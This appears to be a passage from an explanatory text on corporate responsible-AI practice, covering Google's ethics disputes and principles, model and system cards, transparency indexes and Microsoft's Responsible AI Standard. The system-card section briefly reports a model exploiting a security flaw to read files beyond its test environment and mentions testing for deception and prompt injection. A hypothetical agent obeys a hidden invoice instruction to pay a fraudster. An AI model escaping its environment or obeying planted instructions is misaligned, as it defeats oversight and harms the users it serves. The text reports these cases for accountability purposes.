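Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote Gender Shades, joined Google in 2018 and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Both had helped devise model cards. In 2020 they worked with outside researchers on a paper about large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. The paper warned about the energy needed to train such models, about training text too large for anyone to check for racist and sexist material, and about readers taking fluent text as a sign of understanding.

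Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its Google employees' names. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and what they had objected to, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. She also wrote to a group of colleagues that they should stop producing documents about diversity because nothing changed. On December 2, 2020, a manager replied that Google accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and said her message to colleagues was not what the company expected of a manager.

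Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said Gebru had resigned. Gebru said Google had fired her for the paper and for her criticism of how the company treated women and Black employees. Dean said the authors had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and had submitted the paper a day before the deadline, when a review needed two weeks. Members of Gebru's team said Google often approved papers submitted just before a deadline.

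Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had added a special review for papers on "sensitive topics" and that a manager had asked researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one paper. This gave some support to Gebru's side. Pichai apologised to staff for how Google had handled the departure and ordered an inquiry. Google later changed some of its procedures but did not publish the inquiry's findings.

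Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. According to press reports, Mitchell had been using a script to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

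Google's managers clearly decided which research on the risks of Google's products its staff could publish. In one of the seven objectives, Google had promised to share knowledge by publishing research, but that objective gave Gebru no way to challenge the managers' decisions. Outsiders cannot settle whether Mitchell broke a security rule, or whether Gebru's offer to arrange a leaving date amounted to a resignation.

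### What changed in February 2025

Google took on more government work while the 2018 list was still in force. In 2021 it signed Project Nimbus, a contract shared with Amazon to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Nimbus as providing AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons makers. Google has said the work is not aimed at military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Google a share of the cloud contract that replaced JEDI. Employees protested again, but Google fired at least 28 people in April 2024 after sit-ins against Nimbus.

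On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the principles. The new text has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaboration. It has no list of excluded applications.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not pursue them | not mentioned |
| Surveillance | Google will not pursue technology that violates international norms | not mentioned |
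| International law and human rights | Google will not pursue technology whose purpose conflicts with them | Google will use oversight, due diligence and feedback to align its work with them |
| Risk of harm | benefits must substantially outweigh a material risk, with safety constraints | likely benefits must substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
| Bias | avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias | use design, testing and monitoring to avoid unfair bias |

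The last two rows changed little, and reviewers could check an ordinary product much as before. The change to the first two rows matters more. An engineer could object under the 2018 list that a weapon was forbidden, whatever its advantages. Under the 2025 text, the engineer has to argue that the risks are too great compared with the benefits, and an executive who wants the contract can count national security among those benefits.

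James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, explained the revision. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and other organisations had since published their own frameworks. They also cited global competition, arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims.

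Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch objected that Google was abandoning limits it had set for itself, and said this showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. Mitchell told Bloomberg that Google would now probably work on technology that can kill people. The union at Google's parent company, Alphabet, complained that the company had not consulted its employees or the public.

Manyika and Hassabis had a point about general-purpose technology. Google wrote the 2018 list with single-purpose systems, such as weapons, in mind. A model like Gemini can summarise a supply report or help to choose a target, but its main purpose is not to injure people, so Google could have argued that selling it to an army was consistent with the old list. That is a reason to write a more precise rule about military uses, but Google removed the old rule instead.

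### What Google reported in 2026

Richardson and King (2026), in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, called the principles "north star standards" for research, product development and business decisions. Laurie Richardson runs trust and safety at Google, and Helen King was in charge of responsibility at DeepMind.

The full document, Google's *Progress Report* (2026), describes separate reviews for models and for the products built on them. A Launch Review forum at DeepMind approves model releases. Risk experts review product launches centrally, and further forums review particular kinds of application. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team, which looks for harmful outputs that standard tests miss, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. Like Microsoft's review counts, this number doesn't show how many launches the results changed.

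For its most advanced models, Google also sets thresholds at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A newer threshold covers a model's ability to manipulate the people who talk to it. Google tested Gemini 3 against the thresholds and published its reasons for judging the model safe to release. Outside firms, including Apollo Research, also assessed the model, and the UK AI Security Institute had early access.

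The agent that Google added to its Chrome browser shows that this process can produce requirements specific enough to build and test. The agent can interact only with data related to its task. A second model reviews each proposed action and can block any that does not match the user's request. The agent must also stop for approval before it buys something, posts on social media or uses a password.

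An AGI Futures Council, above the launch reviews, advises Alphabet's board and Google's management on long-term risks and opportunities. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Unlike the outside council of 2019, the AGI Futures Council consists of senior managers and board members, so it mostly advises bodies its own members belong to.

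### The classified agreement

In early 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies for agreements without special limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked for assurances on both. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, The Next Web reported.

Alex Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, had begun the year by campaigning against Google's sales of cloud services to US immigration agencies. According to Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), the campaign soon expanded to try to keep Google from signing a military agreement of this kind. DeepMind already had a commitment against supporting "killer robots", and Turner wanted DeepMind to honor it even under pressure. Over several months, Turner asked senior people known for their concern about AI ethics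 to act, and nearly all declined. Turner also wrote a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts. Experts in military and surveillance law reviewed it, but Turner says Google never evaluated it.

Google signed the deal in April, although Turner says senior managers had insisted that the company would not give in. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, told The Verge that the deal could allow the military to use Google's AI for mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. He also said it had caused departures and an attempt to form a union at DeepMind.

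Turner left and published the account in July. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, stopped work the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday. Biddle reports that Liguori resigned in October over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel. In her farewell letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human". Google kept the contract, although staff opposition had ended its part in Maven in 2018.

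Turner writes that Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed". Read literally, this is true only of the text since February 2025. Google wrote in 2026 that it had updated the principles the year before, and Hassabis had helped announce the update. That 2025 update was the relevant change for any employee who had relied on the 2018 list.

On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced changes in DeepMind's leadership. Hassabis took a different role, and Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, left. Johnston suggested that both may have opposed the military agreement, but that is an outsider's inference.

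### Moving the responsibility team

Later that month Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, citing an internal email, reported that Google was moving DeepMind's responsibility team of about 90 people into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the change to early September. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it studies how chatbots affect users psychologically.

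According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026), a summary of the Journal's report, staff told managers that they would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. Google said the move would bring its responsibility teams closer together so they could better shape safety across its models and products.

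Google had given nearly the opposite reason two years earlier, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* (2024) that it was moving responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Testers who work beside the developers hear about problems early, while testers in another division don't report to the managers whose launch they might delay. Global affairs is an odd choice for independence, however, because its lobbyists have their own interest in what the public learns about the company's models.

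The responsible innovation team was also part of global affairs when it blocked releases, so a team's place in the organization does not by itself determine whether it can do so. A better test of the 2026 move would be whether the team that moved still sees new models early enough to test them properly, and whether DeepMind's Launch Review forum holds back a release when the results are bad.

### Products and customers

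Google's principles had their clearest effects on products. The company withheld a facial recognition service, refused to help a lender score applicants, and made its browser agent ask before spending money. In each case, reviewers could examine a particular use, identify the harm and ask for a change, and Google could usually afford it.

Google's choice of customers followed no such pattern. Under the same 2018 list, it withdrew from one Pentagon cloud contract and later joined its replacement. Product reviews would not have settled which customers to accept either. A model can pass every test for bias and harmful content, but whether Google should sell it to an army depends on how the army uses it. When the work is classified, most of Google's reviewers may never find out.

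Turner's proposed framework dealt with this by writing limits and oversight into the contract. Turner also considered the objection that the Pentagon would have refused such terms. It might well have, and Google would then have had to give up either the contract or the limits. But if the Pentagon had agreed, neither side could have dropped the limits on its own, as Google did with its list in 2025.

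## Model cards and internal audits: documenting AI systems

A reviewer who wants a product changed needs to know what its model is for, how the developers tested it and which people it fails. In the late 2010s AI developers had no standard way to record this. Researchers at Google, including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, helped to devise datasheets to document datasets, model cards to document models, and an internal audit that collects both before a launch.

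### The model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers release every model with a one- to two-page record in nine sections. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019 with two worked examples, including a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the smile detector's card contains |
|---|---|
| Model details | built by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto in 2018, version 1 |
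| Intended use | finding smiling photos, adding cartoon smiles, describing pictures to blind people; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | tested by age and sex; skin type, camera and lighting may also matter |
| Metrics | four error rates, with margins of error |
| Evaluation data | part of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | a separate part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | the error rates for each age group, each sex and each combination |
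| Ethical considerations | the photographs show public figures, and the researchers inferred nothing new about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | sex has only two labels; a better test would include skin type |

Like Gender Shades, the card reports results for combinations of groups. To show why, the researchers cited Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a 1976 lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not have done this because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in its factories.

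When the smile detector labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for any other group. It also missed real smiles more often in men than in women. An app that picks out cheerful photographs could probably tolerate these errors, but a developer with many older customers would want to retrain the model before using it.

The other example was a model that scores how toxic an online comment is. Its first version was bad at telling toxic comments from harmless ones if they contained words such as "gay" or "lesbian", and some users noticed this after its release. The fifth version did much better, so a card written for the first would be inaccurate for the fifth. The researchers therefore recommended a new card with each release.

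"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledged that companies might keep training data confidential and that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. It said that standards strict enough to prevent misleading cards were unlikely to come soon, and suggested outside audits as a further check.

### Datasheets for datasets

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed an idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet for datasets has more than fifty questions. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), these include who paid for the dataset and whether its creators got personal data from the people concerned or from someone else. The answers take time to write, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) provides full datasheets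 for only three popular datasets, including the COMPAS records, and uses a shorter form for the rest for lack of resources. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nonetheless recommends that an organisation require a datasheet for every training dataset it admits to its registry.

### The internal audit, stage by stage

Outside auditors, like those behind Gender Shades, usually see only a system's outputs, and only after launch. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, designed an audit for a company's own staff, who can inspect the training data and intervene before release. They illustrated it with two projects at an imaginary consultancy: a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

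The audit begins with scoping. The product team gives the auditors its requirements and a statement of its guiding principles. The auditors then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, which cover who could be affected and how badly. At this point the photo booth seems likely, at worst, to annoy or exclude some customers, while an error by the screening tool could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

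In the mapping stage, the auditors record who works on the system and what each person does, so they know whom to ask later. They interview engineers about choices that the performance figures don't show. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from aerospace and other safety-critical engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the effects of each failure. For the booth, the list includes possible failures affecting autistic customers and people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less common.

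The next stage is artifact collection, in which the auditors use a checklist to make sure they have every document the team should have produced, including model cards and datasheets. If a document is missing, they can sometimes require the team to write it, or they write it themselves. The booth's datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in CelebA are 45 or younger, which may help explain the smile detector's mistakes with older men.

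During testing, the auditors try to provoke the failures on their list. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low, based on how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

In the last stage, reflection, auditors and engineers write a plan together to reduce the risks. The auditors compile the documents into a design history file, as makers of medical devices must, and summarise the findings in a report for the company's leaders. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off unless a customer turns it on. It could then approve the booth, but it might delay or cancel the child abuse screening tool.

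The framework by Raji and colleagues lets auditors who object demand missing documents, rate a risk as high and put their case to the leadership, who decide. It does not give auditors a veto or require anyone's signature before release, and it leaves open how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The framework therefore depends on auditors having enough standing to get a system changed, as does the "effective challenge" that US regulators ask of banks.

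Raji and colleagues warned that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit could become a way to manage the company's reputation. Auditors also depend on the company for their jobs. Gebru and Mitchell, who both worked on the framework, left Google in disputed circumstances within about 13 months of its publication, though not over an audit.

### From model card to system card

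A model card covers one model, but most products combine several. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that could help remove harmful posts in one system and recommend enjoyable ones in another. Meta published a prototype system card for the software that ranks Instagram posts, and by June 2023 it had released 22 cards for Facebook and Instagram (*How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, 2023). The company cautioned that its systems change constantly and that too much detail could help attackers.

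Developers of generative models now use the same name for a far longer document, while Microsoft publishes separate cards for applications and platforms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1, 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. It is over 200 pages long. Much of it concerns matters that the 2019 format did not mention:

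- **Dangerous abilities.** Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.
- **Misuse of agents.** Testers gave the model's coding agent 61 malicious requests, ten times each, and it refused 90.3% of the time. They also tested it against prompt injection.
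- **Alignment.** Anthropic looked for deception and attempts to avoid monitoring. It also disclosed that during an outside partner's test, the model exploited a security flaw to read files beyond its test environment.
- **Model welfare.** One chapter examines whether the model might have interests of its own, including how it describes its circumstances.

The new card has less detail on two subjects central to the older format, training data and results for different groups. Anthropic describes the training data only in general terms, as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic material. It tested for social bias with questions such as which of two people, aged 78 and 22, was forgetful. The model correctly identified every question that did not contain enough information to answer, and it answered 89.9% of the others correctly. Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to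 show how errors differ between groups, but Anthropic reports these scores for all groups together, so a reader cannot tell whether the remaining errors fall mainly on questions about age, race or disability.

### How much developers disclose

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers often left recommended sections of the cards empty. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while about 20% discussed how to interpret its behaviour.

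The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies behind the largest models on how many of 100 items they disclose, such as the sources of their training data. The latest edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | searched public sources |
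| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | asked companies to submit reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | used reports from seven companies and researched six themselves |

The rise and fall are partly due to the index's method. In 2024 companies could earn points by publishing new information in their reports to the index. In 2025 the researchers made several questions harder and added companies that scored poorly. But most companies that appeared in both years also lost points, including Mistral (down 37), Meta (down 29) and OpenAI (down 14). Some disclosed less on the same question than they had the year before. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

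IBM had the highest transparency score in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney had the lowest, with 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the two lowest scorers disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

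Documentation for agents is even thinner. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For 25 of them, the developer published no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 the researchers found no information about outside testing. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about safety.

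The index measures what companies publish, so it misses any tests whose results they kept private. Every company had four weeks to correct its entry, but companies sent substantive comments about only four of the 30 agents.

### Why agents strain the format

A deployer may learn little about an agent from even a complete model card, because the same model can behave very differently with different instructions, tools, permissions or memory. In one of Anthropic's tests, simulated users held long conversations about suicide and self-harm with Claude Fable 5.1. The model responded appropriately throughout 60% of the conversations when it had no standing instructions, and throughout 94% when it had the instructions Anthropic uses on claude.ai. The margins of error were 14 and 7 percentage points respectively, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A company that builds its own product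 on the model cannot assume that the product will match the higher figure.

Giving the same model different tools and permissions produces different agents. A bank that can switch ten tools on or off can build 1,024 of them, and nobody will test them all. Memory also complicates testing, because an agent that keeps notes on past customers may act differently in December than it did in tests before its June launch.

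Often no single organisation knows the whole system. Staufer and colleagues describe Breeze, a product from the software company HubSpot that lets businesses build agents from templates. By default, Breeze agents ask for approval before they act, but customers can let them run in the background without it. HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use the agents, and customers cannot inspect the OpenAI models the agents run on. Either could document its own part accurately and still miss a failure that arises from how the parts combine.

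### Tracing an agent's actions

Some researchers therefore want a record of what the agent does while it runs, in addition to a description written beforehand. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose recording the origin of each action, so that investigators can trace a harm first to a component, such as a model or tool, and then to whoever built, deployed or maintained it. They measure each party's contribution by comparing two probabilities:

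contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, if that party's part is neutralised)

Suppose a bank's agent reads a hidden instruction in an invoice and pays a fraudster. Engineers replay the episode many times, and the payment goes through in 90% of runs. If they replace the supplier's invoice reader with one that removes hidden text, the rate falls to 10%, so the supplier's contribution is 0.8. If they instead keep the original reader but restore an approval step the bank had switched off, the rate falls from 90% to 50%, so the bank's contribution is 0.4.

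The supplier would then bear twice as much responsibility as the bank, if both should have foreseen the harm. A party that could not reasonably have foreseen it would bear none. But companies could not escape responsibility by keeping poor records or skipping safety tests, because the standard is what a well-informed organisation in their position would have expected. Any remaining responsibility would go to institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but did not.

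The method would be hard to apply after a real accident. Engineers would need a record of everything the agent read, and the websites and inboxes may have changed since. They would also have to agree on what "neutralising" a party's part means. Hu and colleagues call the measure a theoretical anchor and do not expect anyone to observe it directly. However, their early experiments suggest that software can estimate it while an agent is running.

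Many products do not give users even the basic records an audit would need. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions, while 12 either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Only ChatGPT Agent attached a digital signature to each request it sent to a website. The signature lets the website confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but it does not show why the agent made the request or whose instruction it was following.

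### Whether the documents are a formality

A company can fill in every section of a model card without changing its product. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

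Long documents are also hard to check. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, gives the length of Anthropic's June 2026 card as 319 pages, and the reviewer admits to skipping parts. Two days after publishing that card, Anthropic had to correct several charts that carried the wrong model's name. Few people affected by a model will read that much. Mitchell and colleagues had hoped these people would use model cards to seek remedies, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better.

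Those readers are the main reason to think the documents matter. A business that buys a model has to satisfy its own lawyers and customers, and the EU and California now require some developers to document their models. The scores in the transparency index fit this explanation. The three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also scored slightly higher than those that did not. But these are only correlations, and Amazon, which the researchers also class as focused on businesses, finished in the middle group.

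Anthropic's September card also includes unfavorable findings. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and reported that the new model did worse than its predecessors on some safety tests. Reviewers also noticed that the model sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, so Anthropic rewrote the model's instructions on claude.ai before launch. This partly fixed the problem there, but companies that build on the model directly have to add their own safeguards.

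## Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard: turning principles into requirements

A model card records what a team found about its model, but it doesn't specify what the team must look for or what it must do about a bad result. Microsoft set these requirements in an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. Staff began using the first version in autumn 2019, and Microsoft (2022) published the second in June 2022. The company has since rewritten the Standard, partly to deal with agents.

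### From fairness to a list of tasks

An engineer cannot test whether a system meets Microsoft's fairness principle, "AI systems should treat all people fairly." The 2022 Standard therefore divides the company's six principles into 17 goals, and most of the goals into requirements, which are specific steps a team must complete. The goals for privacy, security and inclusiveness refer teams to other company policies instead. Many requirements come with recommended tools, such as Fairlearn.

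Fairness has three goals:

- **Quality of service (F1).** A system should work about as well for one demographic group as for another.
- **Allocation (F2).** A system that affects who gets things like loans, jobs, housing or healthcare should keep differences in outcome between groups as small as possible.
- **Stereotyping (F3).** A system that describes or depicts people should avoid stereotyping, demeaning or erasing groups.

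The allocation goal specifies which fairness measure to use, which the fairness toolkits leave open. A team must set a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive the loan or the job. Microsoft lets the team choose that limit and decide which "justifiable factors" can explain a remaining gap. In the earlier example of a bank with two groups of applicants, a perfect forecast of repayment led to approval rates of 80% and 60%. A team that had set a limit of ten percentage points would have to look for ways to shrink that gap, with a lawyer's advice, and document any justifiable factors behind what remained, which might well include the difference in repayment.

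### The speech recognition study

Speech recognition falls under the quality of service goal, and Microsoft based that goal's steps on its own response to an outside audit. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They cut the interviews into short clips and matched the two groups' clips by length and by the speaker's age and gender. Then they compared each machine transcript with a human one:

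word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the human transcript. If a speaker says 20 words and the software gets two wrong, drops one and adds one, the rate is 4/20, or 0.2.

Microsoft's software was the most accurate of the five, but its error rate was still 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers. The averages for all five were 0.35 and 0.19. If an error rate above 0.5 makes a transcript unusable, the software typically failed on 23% of clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of clips from white speakers.

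Koenecke and colleagues also looked for the cause. The software's vocabulary covered at least 98% of the words either group used, and the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. This suggests that the fault lay in the part of the software that interprets sound, probably because it was trained on too few recordings of African American speech. The Black speakers came from North Carolina, New York and Washington, DC, and the white speakers from California, so region may explain some of the gap. Dialect seems to matter too, since Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used fewer features of African American Vernacular English than those in the other two places, and the software transcribed their speech nearly as well as that of the white Californians.

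These errors waste time, and Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* that the errors also made African American users feel othered.

In the post introducing the Standard, Microsoft (2022) admitted that its testing before release had not properly covered how people from different backgrounds and regions speak. After the study, it brought in a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied recordings, which raised the question of how to respectfully approach the communities involved. The post gives no new error rates, so it does not show how much the gap narrowed.

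Goal F1 turns this response into nine requirements. The table condenses them and shows roughly what a speech-to-text team would have to produce.

| Step | Evidence from the team |
|---|---|
| Identify groups at risk of worse service | a list in the impact assessment, such as Black speakers, with Black men also listed separately |
| Check the data and fill gaps | a record of how much speech comes from each group and what the team added |
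| Plan the test | the components to test, the measure (word error rate) and a description of the test recordings |
| Set release criteria | a maximum difference between groups, and any minimum level for all of them |
| Test, and redesign if necessary | the results before release, and a schedule for repeating the test |
| Explain what remains | any justifiable factors, such as background noise |
| Tell customers | a public notice of groups that may get worse service than the targets allow |

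The team enters the list of groups in Microsoft's impact assessment template, ranks them, and explains how the goal applies to them. The team must consider combinations of characteristics as well as single ones. Looking at race alone would have missed a difference in the 2020 study, where the five systems had an average error rate of 0.41 for Black men and 0.30 for Black women.

The Standard sets no numerical limits. Each team chooses its own, and may apply them to either the absolute or the relative difference between groups. If Microsoft halved its 2020 error rates to 0.135 for Black speakers and 0.075 for white speakers, the absolute gap would fall from 0.12 to 0.06, and the service would meet a limit of 0.1. But it would still make 1.8 times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers.

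The team must write down its limit before testing, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever gap it found is acceptable. But it can still release a service that misses the limit if it has tried to improve the design, documented the results and told customers. Under some other goals, a team that misses its criteria must agree with its reviewers on a plan for managing the problem until it can close the gap. Reviewers have their clearest chance to refuse much earlier, because development cannot start until they approve the team's impact assessment. The team must then update the assessment at least once a year and before each new release stage.

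### Sensitive uses and the face-analysis features

A system also needs a "Sensitive Uses" review if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, pose a risk of serious injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives the examples of software that decides which patients get care first, safety alerts in factories, and cameras in public places that could restrict the right to assemble.

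Under the 2022 Standard, the product team answered the questions that determined whether a trigger applied, so the process relied on the team to describe its own system accurately. If a trigger applied, the team had to report the system to the Office of Responsible AI and follow any extra requirements from the review. Some sensitive uses required higher quality than the system's ordinary uses, and if the system fell short, the office decided what to do next. On paper, at least, the office was in a stronger position than Google's responsible innovation team, which most product teams could choose not to consult.

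One early review concerned Custom Neural Voice, which can imitate a real person's voice closely enough to deceive listeners. Microsoft responded by restricting who could use the service, defining acceptable uses, and adding technical checks to make sure the speaker had taken part.

In June 2022 Microsoft put similar controls on facial recognition. According to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, new customers had to apply for access, and existing customers had until June 30, 2023, to get their uses approved. Simpler functions, such as locating a face in a picture or detecting blur, stayed open to everyone.

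Microsoft went further with features that were supposed to infer a person's emotions, gender or age, or to detect a smile, hair, facial hair or makeup. It closed these to new customers immediately and to existing ones a year later. It did so under a different part of the Standard, the goal that a system must be fit for its purpose, which requires a team to document how well a model's output represents what it is meant to measure. Microsoft found that experts had no agreed definition of emotion, a problem more training data would not solve, and that nobody could generalise the link between expressions and feelings across regions and groups of people.

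Gender was a different case because the software had become quite accurate. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% in the 2018 re-audit that followed Gender Shades. But Microsoft also objected that customers could use gender labels to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. In VentureBeat's *Microsoft's new moves in responsible AI*, Gartner analyst Annette Zimmermann suggested that the company dropped the features because it might have no control over how customers used them. That would also explain why Microsoft kept the features in Seeing AI, its own app for blind people, where it decides how to use them.

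### Closing the ethics and society team

An engineer who reads a requirement may still not know how it applies to their product. For several years Microsoft's ethics and society team helped with this. The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, one former member says that colleagues would read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and reply, "I don't know how this applies." The team showed them how the principles applied, and wrote rules where none existed. It also designed a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product could do.

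In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told staff that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. (Scott also co-leads Microsoft's Responsible AI Council.) When an employee asked him to reconsider, Montgomery declined but said the team was not going away. On March 6, 2023, a few weeks after the launch of Bing Chat, Microsoft told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team. The company was cutting 10,000 jobs at the time.

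The team had recently written a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Testers had found that a prompt with little more than an artist's name produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace where users who searched for an artist could buy that artist's work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

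Microsoft praised the team's "trailblazing work" in its reply about the closure, which Meyer (2023) also reported in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*. The company said that over six years it had increased the number of people accountable for its principles, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. Moving specialists into product teams is a reasonable policy, and Google later gave a similar reason for moving its own responsible AI staff closer to its developers. But an increase in the number of accountable people does not show that anyone took over this team's job, and employees said nobody had.

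### The 2026 rewrite

Microsoft kept adding to the Standard as the technology changed. It wrote requirements for generative AI in 2023, and over the next two years it issued separate guidance on subjects such as long-term memory and agents that operate a computer. It also published a framework for its most advanced models. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams then helped rewrite the whole Standard, and the Transparency Report describes the result.

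The new version has a chapter for developing AI and another for deploying it. Microsoft had written the 2022 requirements mainly for teams that build the system. Under those requirements, for example, a team must reconsider the training data and training algorithm if a group of users gets worse service, but a team using another company's finished product cannot do this. Under the Deployer Chapter, a team that wants to introduce such a product, for employees or the public, starts with the developer's documentation. It checks whether the use is sensitive or restricted, and cannot go ahead if it is restricted. It then considers how people could misuse the product or rely on it too much, and documents any remaining risk and its reasons for proceeding. After launch, it must monitor the product and have a plan for incidents.

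None of the report's four deployment examples shows how this chapter is applied, because all four involve Microsoft's own products, which the Developer Chapter covers.

Microsoft now has separate requirements for models, platforms on which customers build, and finished applications. The 2022 Standard asked every team to list its system's intended uses and test for them. This suits a speech-to-text service, but the developers of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything that other teams will build with it. Separate requirements let each team deal with the risks it can control. For the image model MAI-Image-2, the developers filtered violent and abusive pictures out of the training data. Before offering the model to customers on Microsoft's Foundry platform, staff added filters for requests and outputs, with stricter settings for images of children. The team that put it into Bing Image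 Creator added automated judges to scan the finished pictures. Agents can appear at any of the three levels, so Microsoft did not create a separate level for them.

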